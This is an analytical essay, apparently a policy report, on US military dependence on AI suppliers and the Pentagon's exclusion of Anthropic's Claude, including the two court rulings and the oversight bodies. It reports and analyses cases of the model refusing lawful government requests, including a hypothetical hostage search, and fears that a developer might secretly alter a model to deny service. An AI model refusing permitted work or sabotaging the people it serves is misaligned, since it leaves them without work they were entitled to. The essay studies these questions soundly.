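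In *Platforms on the Frontline*, Hoijtink and van der Kist explain how it becomes harder over time for the military to leave a software platform. Palantir sends its own engineers to train staff and fit the software to each customer's work. Other companies build applications on the platform, and each new one gives the military another reason to stay. Hoijtink and van der Kist argue partly by analogy with Airbnb and Facebook, which is imperfect because the Pentagon has far more bargaining power than an Airbnb host. Still, bargaining power does not always make it easy to leave. Toh and Mullins link to a report of a US Navy cloud that could not be moved off Microsoft's Azure without being rebuilt.

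The Pentagon's break with Anthropic also suggests that the platform is harder to replace than the model. Other developers' models replaced Claude in Maven within months, while Palantir's position did not change.

### When the supplier runs the service itself

Starlink and Microsoft's cloud show what a supplier can do when it runs a service day to day, though neither is a frontier model.

In September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats, guided through Starlink, toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, but the boats lost their connection. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk originally said Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Isaacson soon corrected this. Coverage there had never been on, though the Ukrainians believed it was, and Musk refused their urgent request to activate it. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX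 complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions prevented him from serving Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president.

Musk therefore declined to extend a service rather than cut one off during an attack. (Reuters reported in 2025 that he did order a shutdown over other parts of Ukraine later that month. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.) The correction makes his conduct easier to defend, since a company may reasonably hesitate to join an attack on a foreign fleet, but it makes less difference to Ukraine's dependence on the service. Ukrainian planners learned where the service ended only when they needed it, and a commander who has never tested what a model refuses could find out the same way.

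The episode also showed a gap in American civilian control, because SpaceX was making a decision about a war without clear instructions from any elected official. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which at least gave the government a formal say in the terms.

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry, because Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The decision followed a review that Microsoft opened after the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using its Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

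Microsoft owned the data centers, yet it learned of the problem from journalists. It had promised customers not to read their content, so its review relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages. A few months earlier, it had acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. A developer that can read logs will not necessarily do so, and an AI developer that gave the Pentagon a similar privacy promise might also need a leak before it could enforce its limits.

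The withdrawal was precise, which supports limits that a supplier can apply to one use at a time. It was less effective at stopping the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's European data center within days of the original story, apparently to another American cloud. A supplier acting alone can end its own part in a practice, but a customer with time and money can usually find another supplier.

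### How long it took to leave Claude

The Pentagon's move off Claude is the best available measure of how much a military depends on an AI model's vendor. By Anthropic's account, the military had used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. On February 27, 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A March 5 memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer set a 180-day limit for removing it from all systems, and that period ended around September 1.

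In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, Vincent reported, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael also said that Maven had switched "months ago". On October 5, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 puts the delay at about two months, but the dates suggest just over one.

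Replacing Claude therefore took about seven months, even with a firm order from the president, several companies eager for the work, and an old model that kept running in the meantime. An organization with less money or determination would probably need longer.

It is harder to tell whether the replacements work as well. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir sells the platform, so Sankar is not a neutral witness. Michael's figure of 90 percent is also hard to interpret, because he did not explain what it was a percentage of. If he was counting systems, the last tenth could have included the hardest and most important ones.

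In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, and that the Pentagon was reportedly struggling to remove the model from critical systems. But the reports of trouble they link to date from March, when the work had barely begun, so the October reports deserve more weight on whether Claude is gone. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The agency may have continued using it under different rules.

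The seven months show how hard it is to change suppliers, which is different from losing one overnight. Anthropic could not turn off the installed copies, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. If the military had been using Claude in Anthropic's own cloud, and the company had been as hostile as Michael believed, those seven months would have been dangerous.

### Allies that buy American systems

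An ally that runs an American model on an American platform depends on the company and the US government, neither of which its own voters can remove. For example, when Trump ordered Claude dropped, a foreign ministry of defense that had built its work around Claude inside Palantir's software could have lost the model because of a dispute in Washington.

In *Public–Private Relationships in European Defence Tech*, Sylvia counts a service as a dependence if it has few or no alternatives or costs too much to change. European forces have several such dependences. Amazon, Microsoft and Google largely dominate the cloud services that European defense relies on. Half of the 12 major suppliers that Sylvia lists for storing and processing military data are American, and that share probably understates the reliance on American companies, because the list does not weight suppliers by size. France's domestic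 intelligence agency and Britain's defense ministry both have contracts with Palantir, and NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025.

Data analysis is more open to competition. Smaller European firms are bidding for the large contracts, and many advertise themselves as a local alternative to Palantir. Their results vary by country. The cloud market is harder to enter because data centers are so expensive to build.

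Governments that want more "sovereignty" over these systems often mean different things by it. Sylvia lists eight possible meanings, from keeping data inside the country to controlling who has access to it. The difference mattered in the Microsoft case, where much of the Israeli unit's data was stored in the Netherlands, but this did not give the Dutch or Israeli government the power to keep the service running, because that decision was made by Microsoft, an American company.

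The US government can also cut off access directly. In March 2025, it temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been supplying through an American program. A second American supplier protects an ally if one company refuses to provide a service, but not if the US government suspends access.

### Reducing the dependence

Michael's remedy is to use several suppliers. He pointed out that even without a dispute, the Pentagon would have been in trouble if its only model had fallen behind its rivals. Having several suppliers also makes the Pentagon's threats to leave more believable, but only if it can switch in practice. Staff write instructions to suit one model, and another may respond to them badly, so an office can't rely on a backup it has never used for its own work. The Pentagon could require offices to switch models on important systems for a day every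 few months and record what breaks.

Using several models also gives limited protection if they all depend on the same platform or cloud. Toh and Mullins therefore want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and maintain the data systems that AI models draw on. Agencies could still buy commercial models, but the Pentagon would control how the data is organized and how a new supplier connects to it. This would address the deeper dependence on Maven, which remains when the Pentagon only swaps models. It would be slow and expensive, as Toh and Mullins admit, and it would require engineers whom the government has trouble hiring. It seems most worthwhile for targeting and intelligence data and hard to justify for ordinary office work.

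Government-run models would go further, but training one that matches the best commercial models would take enormous sums and scarce researchers. A cheaper option is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can run and retrain it. Scale AI, a defense contractor, has already adapted Meta's Llama for military planning, but Hoijtink and van der Kist recount that experts who saw a demonstration of airstrike planning called its answers "flawed" and "worthless". Open models also tend to trail the strongest closed ones.

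If the military ran its own models, it would have all five powers. That would solve the problem of a company's veto, but it would also remove an outsider who might notice an abuse or refuse to help with it. In Avant's terms, functional control would improve, but political control would depend entirely on how well Congress and the courts could see what the military was doing.

The cheapest remedy is a better contract. An opinion article, Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch*, proposes that for critical AI the government keep the authority, and the technical means, to do four things:

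- stop the system
- freeze an approved version
- return to an earlier version
- continue essential operations if the relationship with the vendor fails

The Pentagon already had the technical means to do most of this with Claude on classified networks. The clause would matter more for models in a developer's own cloud, where the developer can retire a version that the customer depends on. A right to roll back is little use unless someone has kept the old weights, the computers that can run them and the test results. A frozen model's faults remain, so the contract should require the developer to report serious ones for as long as the military uses that version.

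Developers can reasonably object to the fourth item, because if the government can keep using a model indefinitely after the relationship ends, a company that discovers a grave abuse can no longer withdraw its product. It would be fairer to let the military keep using the model for a limited transition period, say nine months, a little longer than it took to replace Claude, but not for the disputed purpose. On a classified network, the company would still have to trust the Pentagon to respect that exception, unless an independent inspector with a clearance could read the logs.

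## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the court rulings

Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the two sides could have parted as an ordinary buyer and seller. Instead, the government tried to bar Anthropic from all federal work and from doing business with any military contractor. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions about much the same events.

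### From the deadline to the removal order

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Michael traded draft language by email from December. By January the press was covering the disagreement, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California later found that the private talks were consistently respectful.

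On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's wording. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's head of policy, who attended, recalled that Hegseth said nothing about the model being unsafe or open to tampering, and the government did not dispute her account.

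Amodei publicly refused on **February 26**.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", although Anthropic would keep serving the military for up to six months.

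The formal justification came after the announcements. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated March 2. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The D.C. Circuit dates this order to March 6, according to Bot Mutiny, while the California court dates it to March 5. Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9.

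### What each sanction could reach

| Sanction | What happened | Legal reach |
|---|---|---|
| Canceling contracts | The Pentagon canceled them | The Pentagon's own purchases; nobody disputes its right to choose suppliers |
| Ban across the federal government | Trump ordered it on February 27; the California court blocked it | Every agency, including those with no security role |
| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Hegseth announced it on February 27; the California court struck it down | On its face, all business between Anthropic and any military supplier; the government conceded that no statute allowed this |
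| Exclusion under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Hegseth imposed it on March 3; the California court struck it down | Pentagon contracts and subcontracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Hegseth imposed it on March 3; the D.C. Circuit upheld it | Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, and subcontracts that use Anthropic to do work for the Pentagon |
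| Defense Production Act | Hegseth threatened it on February 24 but never used it | Compulsory supply; no court has decided whether it could force a developer to remove a model's restrictions |

The two bans announced on February 27 went far beyond military systems. According to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, for example, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not have been a defense contractor.

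In court, the Justice Department described a much smaller penalty. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, reports the department's assurance that under section 3252, contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The department said they could even use it under a general license to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. But Hegseth never withdrew his post, and at the March hearing the government's lawyers would not agree to an order blocking the contractor ban.

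The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders. Anthropic could arguably have met such an order by delivering Claude as it was. Dropping a term from the usage policy only requires changing its wording, but removing refusals that were trained into the model requires training a different one. The power to prioritize an order probably does not extend to requiring a company to redesign its product.

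The California court thought the threat undermined the government's case, because the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. The two positions are partly compatible, since an official could reasonably think that a product is indispensable but its maker's conditions are unacceptable, and then try either to remove the conditions or to drop the product. But an official who truly feared that Anthropic would sabotage the model would be unlikely to order the company to rebuild it.

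### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth's determination relied on two laws with similar wording.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congress enacted it after warnings in 2010 about attacks on military networks | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
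| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
| Main safeguard | A report to Congress on the milder measures considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay if the need is urgent |
| Where a supplier sues | Ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

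Both laws also require the official to find in writing that the action is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

Anthropic could not combine its challenges because all disputes over the use of the 2018 law must go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The older law has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged the designation made under it in San Francisco, together with the two announcements of February 27.

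### The rulings in California

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin blocked the presidential ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation with a preliminary injunction, which holds while a case is pending. The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and hire other developers. On August 27, she granted Anthropic summary judgment, a final decision without a trial, on every claim except that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for a few agencies that had not taken part or had taken only interim steps.

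Her most important finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Under the test she used, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the sanctions. The government then had to show that it would have imposed them anyway. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology" in his post. Michael had written in his memo that the risk rose partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

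Lin also noted that Anthropic's prohibitions had been in place for about two years without alarming anyone. During that time, the Pentagon cleared the company's facilities for top secret work after an 18-month vetting. She concluded that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic.

The government's lawyers said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, whatever its contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had signed. This step in her argument is less convincing, because Anthropic's refusal could have caused the fear, in which case signing might well have prevented it.

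She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by imposing the sanctions without notice or a chance to respond. Michael's memo wrongly assumed that Anthropic could access models while they were running. With a hearing, the company could have corrected that mistake in a day, but it saw the memo only after it sued.

Finally, she ruled that section 3252 did not apply. She read "adversary" and "subvert" as referring to hidden attacks, not to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped the law's main safeguard. He sent identical letters to six congressional committees without discussing what milder measures he had considered.

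### "Manipulate" and "deny"

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 a panel of three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, declined to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while they considered it. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of a court managing how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

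On September 25 the panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined him. The case turned on two ordinary verbs, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. The majority defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". With those definitions, the argument runs as follows:

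1. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it skillfully controls the model's design.
2. When Claude refuses a task, it declines to allow the user something.
3. Anthropic may therefore "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use, which the law counts as a supply-chain risk.

No bad motive is necessary. The majority wrote that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

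Henderson dissented. She used the same rules of interpretation, together with the law's history, and concluded that Congress had aimed at "nefarious actors" and their "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also objected that, under the majority's definitions, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable would be more than a risk, because it would be *certain* to manipulate its product.

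The text partly supports the majority, since the 2018 law covers "any person" where the older one covers only an adversary, and it attaches "maliciously" to just one verb in its list. Henderson's reading still seems better, because people normally take the last item in a list such as "sabotage... or otherwise manipulate" to resemble the items before it. The majority's definitions are also too broad. Under them, a mapping program that stops working when its license expires would "decline to allow" its use, which nobody would call a supply-chain attack. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that Congress's own record describes different threats from those the majority drew from dictionary definitions.

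The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning on speech. The judges agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion hurt the company, but they found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon kept awarding it work. The Pentagon continued to negotiate when Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and it excluded the company only after the contract talks had failed. Henderson did not reach this question because she thought the statute already decided the case.

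The different wording of the two laws can explain why the courts disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk, but not why they disagreed about speech, since both were judging the same officials' motives in the same week. They disagreed about speech partly because Lin required the government to show that it would have acted without the speech, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to show that speech was the cause. Lin was also judging the two social media announcements, which contained the angriest language, as sanctions in their own right.

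### What has happened since

Both rulings apply for now, each to a different sanction. The Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain, but the bans on other agencies and on contractors' unrelated business are void.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The company also points to the ruling's conflict with Lin's decision and contends that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required.

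The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but a split panel and a conflicting decision elsewhere make a rehearing more likely than usual. In the California case, the government's appeal of the March injunction had been waiting for the D.C. Circuit, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling too.

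### The operational argument for excluding Claude

The government's position is much stronger than Michael's memo made it look, because the government can argue it without assuming that Anthropic would act in bad faith or that it has access it does not have. The memo assumed both. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, a government lawyer also assumed bad faith at an early hearing, saying the worry was that Anthropic would "manipulate the software" if it objected to what the Pentagon was doing.

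Anthropic blocks Claude from a few specific tasks, such as making biological weapons, and also trains it to weigh general principles. The D.C. Circuit quotes the company's chief science officer, who listed "individual privacy and political freedom" among them. Principles help a model handle unforeseen situations, but they also mean that no one, including Anthropic, can list every lawful request that Claude will refuse.

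An officer trying to find hostages might ask the model to compare intercepted calls with a list of phone numbers, some of them American. Even if the search is lawful, the model might decline. The officer cannot tell whether the cause is a fault, an unlucky choice of words or a value that the developer deliberately taught it, and the cause hardly matters when hostages' lives are at stake.

Anthropic had also told the Pentagon which lawful uses it opposed, and it would train every later version of Claude. An official might sensibly ask whether those views would affect the next model's training, even if nobody at the company intended harm. Canceling the direct contract would not remove that concern, since Claude was also inside other contractors' products. Wrongly relying on a model is also a worse mistake than wrongly excluding a company, because people may die, whereas an excluded company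 loses money.

Thayer (2026) makes a short argument along these lines in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He was the only outside party to file a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders uncertain. The majority added the constitutional point that the president and the secretary of war, not a court, "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

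The recorded incidents add little to this argument. The majority relied on refusals that had blocked government users, but in the best-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had the wrong version of Claude. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Lin's order, that dispute amounted to one executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the sanctions that the company had no objection to that use.

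A commander doesn't have to wait for equipment to fail before replacing it, so the operational argument is a good and probably sufficient reason to stop using Claude for critical work. It is a weaker reason for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. It doesn't justify stopping the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude on a website.

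### Was the punishment proportionate?

Anthropic showed little sign of shirking in Feaver's sense, since it openly declined to sign new terms. The government could respond by buying from other companies, which would have cost Anthropic up to $200 million over two years, the ceiling on its July 2025 agreement.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling. The company made that estimate for its lawsuit, and the injunction came within a month, so the actual loss is hard to establish. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing in April and June, but Lin gave them little weight because they came after the injunction.

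Officials also had milder tools. Federal rules let them bar an irresponsible contractor after giving it notice and a chance to respond. Other contractors then generally can't give the barred company subcontracts worth more than $45,000, unless they are buying ordinary off-the-shelf products. That exception might have left some copies of Claude in place, but the Pentagon could have addressed those by adding a requirement to its own contracts.

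Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was unusual because it tried to restrict the company's relationships with other private companies, over which the Pentagon had no authority. When Truman dismissed MacArthur, he took away a command that he had the authority to give. He did not forbid companies that did business with the army to employ the general, and MacArthur later chaired one of them, Remington Rand.

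The narrower exclusion that survived in the D.C. Circuit is easier to defend as proportionate. It concerns the military's own supply chain, and its practical effect is close to that of a customer leaving and telling its contractors to do the same. The label makes it harsher than that. Congress wrote the label with saboteurs in mind, and according to Lin's March ruling, the government had never before applied it to an American company.

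### What other suppliers learned

Before any court had ruled, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about staying with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The agency had no role in the dispute. Trade associations told Lin's court that the measures had led to "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray".

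Legal uncertainty extended the penalty beyond what the law required. The Justice Department's reassurances concerned section 3252, so contractors could not be sure they also applied to section 4713. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. This is prudent advice for a company that earns most of its money from the Pentagon and could easily use a different model. If enough contractors stop, Hegseth will get much of the boycott that he had no authority to order.

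The effect on rival developers is harder to measure. They did not abandon defense work, and OpenAI still won some written limits, so the punishment did not end bargaining, but developers now risk more if they bargain badly. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A group of 38 people who work on AI told Lin's court that the sanctions would "chill" professional debate about the technology's dangers. All of these people favored Anthropic and had reason to stress the harm, though their fear is itself evidence of the lesson they took from the punishment.

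The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could make AI developers less open about their models. The court relied heavily on Anthropic's own descriptions of how it trains Claude to refuse. Other developers do similar training, and on the majority's definitions, OpenAI's filters also "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" some uses. OpenAI avoids the label only because the Pentagon has not decided that excluding it is necessary. A developer that wants to avoid the label would therefore publish less about its training, and its engineers would hesitate to warn the Pentagon that a model is unfit for a task. The military would then know less about the products it relies on, which is the problem the exclusion was supposed to address.

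### Civilian control or a penalty for speech?

Hegseth and Trump presented the sanctions as a defense of civilian control. Hegseth wrote that the commander in chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a post in which Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made the same argument after the April order. They were right that the government should choose the military's tools, and Anthropic agreed. If Hegseth had only ended the contracts and removed Claude, that would have been a straightforward exercise of civilian control, even if his reasons were poor.

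The Pentagon probably excluded Anthropic because the company refused its contract terms, but much of the severity was probably punishment for public criticism. The D.C. Circuit's timeline is good evidence that the contract dispute triggered the break. On February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation unless the company signed. But the timeline does not explain why the government went so far beyond ending the contract. Anger at public criticism explains a ban on civilian agencies or on contractors' chatbots better than a fear about military software, which cannot account for either. Michael's memo also listed the company's conduct in the press among the things that had raised the risk.

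That matters for civilian control because voters and Congress can oversee the military's use of AI only if they hear about its problems, and developers are among the few who know about them. The power to impose ruinous penalties on a supplier for speaking publicly gives an official more control over the company, but it also deprives the public of a source of information about the official.

The secretary of defense is also an agent, and Congress is one of his principals. It gave him the power to exclude risky suppliers on certain conditions, including that he report the milder measures he had considered. He departed from those instructions when he announced the penalty first, had the memo written afterward, and sent the committees letters that did not discuss milder measures. Lin treated this as a serious breach. The committees had their own means of demanding an answer and did not need to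 wait for a judge.

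## Oversight by testers, lawyers, inspectors and Congress

Members of Congress cannot test an AI model themselves, so they depend on people inside the Pentagon to find and report its faults. Five groups do most of this work. Some can stop a system, while others can only describe what went wrong.

| Who inspects | What they check | What they can block | Where the power comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
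| Operational test office | Whether a major system works in realistic conditions | Inadequate test plans; full production, until the office has reported | Statute |
| Military lawyers | Whether troops can lawfully use a weapon | A weapon that fails the review | Mainly Pentagon policy |
| Senior officials applying Directive 3000.09 | Whether an autonomous weapon leaves room for human judgment | Development and fielding | Pentagon policy |
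| Contracting officers | Prices, terms and delivery | A contract or a payment | Statute and regulation |
| Inspectors general | Waste, abuse and broken rules | Nothing directly, though they report to Congress | Statute |

The last column has mattered more since January 2026, when the Pentagon created a board that can waive the department's policies but not statutes.

### The operational test office

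Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after complaints that the armed services were evaluating their own weapons. The director approves each major program's plan for testing with ordinary troops in realistic conditions. A program cannot move from its first small batches to full production until the director reports whether the tests were adequate and the system works. The secretary of defense can go ahead after a bad report, but Congress gets the same report and can withhold the money.

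In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said that much of its work duplicated testing elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) counts 268 weapons systems under the office's oversight, almost six for each remaining person. The services still run their own tests, but the cut weakens the independent check on them.

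Such a check is most useful when a system combines several companies' products. In one Navy exercise off California, sailors had so much trouble steering another company's drone boats with Anduril's software that the Navy called a safety stand-down. Anduril said it later fixed the problem. Tests by either supplier alone might have missed it. Likewise, when a language model runs inside Palantir's platform, tests by Palantir or the model's developer alone might miss a problem.

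The office was built for aircraft and missiles, though, and its main power fits AI models badly. When the Pentagon buys a chatbot as a commercial service, there is no full-production decision for the office's report to delay. Developers also release new models every few months, so by the end of a four-month test, the military might have already replaced the version tested. The Pentagon could keep using the tested version, but then its staff would be working with an older model.

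### Lawyers who review weapons

Before the military buys a weapon, its lawyers check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a military target. Many countries do this because Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires it. The United States never ratified that treaty but does similar reviews under its own policy.

Software, unlike a rifle, can keep changing after it passes the review. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that lawyers should review an AI system again whenever an update or retraining changes it beyond a certain threshold, and that contracts should oblige manufacturers to accept repeated reviews. The essay doesn't specify the threshold, which would be hard to set because a new version of a language model may behave slightly differently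 in thousands of situations without any single change that a lawyer would call significant. Lawyers may also never review the model, because a program that summarizes intelligence is not obviously a weapon, even if a strike depends on the summary.

In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". Later that year he approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. Neither step abolished weapons reviews, and a secretary can reasonably want legal advisers he trusts. But the dismissals give military lawyers a reason to approve doubtful systems, much as the Oppenheimer hearing gave scientists a reason to keep quiet.

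### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" without further help from a person. A semiautonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development to check that its design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must review it again before fielding to check that troops can use it lawfully.

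Toh and Ayoub cite the Congressional Research Service, which reads "appropriate levels" as requiring broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. That need not include a person approving each strike. OpenAI's agreement bars its model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy "requires human control". If the directive does not require a person to approve each strike, this limit may exclude very little.

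In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever needed the review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true. Officials can skip the review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. The directive also exempts autonomous systems that use nonlethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a beam that disables a radar.

Frontier models mostly fall outside the directive because an officer selects the targets, which makes the system semiautonomous, so it needs no senior review. This is true even if a model proposes 40 targets an hour and the officer approves all of them after 90 seconds each. A separate Biden administration memorandum, NSM-25, covers models that identify targets. It requires testing and a risk assessment, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive both for a year at a time and renew the waiver indefinitely. The agency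 must keep a list of its "high-impact" uses but does not have to show it to Congress. In March 2026 the Trump administration was still considering how to change the memorandum.

Even for weapons the directive covers, the 2023 revision loosened the testing standard. The old text required tests to "ensure" that a weapon minimized failures, while the new one calls for "sufficient confidence". The new wording is more realistic, since no test can rule out every failure of a black-box model. But the directive sets no numerical threshold, so a program office could accept 300 trials without a serious failure, which by testers' rule of thumb suggest a failure rate below about 1 in 100, or require 30,000, which suggest a rate below about 1 in 10,000.

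### Contracting officers and inspectors general

A contracting officer can refuse to sign a contract or withhold payment. For large contracts without real competition, the officer can also demand certified cost figures from the supplier under the 1962 Truth in Negotiations Act. Commercial products are exempt because other buyers are supposed to keep their prices reasonable. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon had applied this exemption to licenses for Maven, although few civilian customers need software that handles classified data and suggests targets. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025), Gledhill warned that Congress's draft defense act would weaken cost disclosures and testing requirements.

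Contracting officers also need technical help to judge what they are buying. In 2021 the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office gave suppliers worksheets with questions about how they measured performance and prevented tampering. A year later it found that suppliers were leaving out even basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The office removed the guidelines behind the worksheets from its website in 2025.

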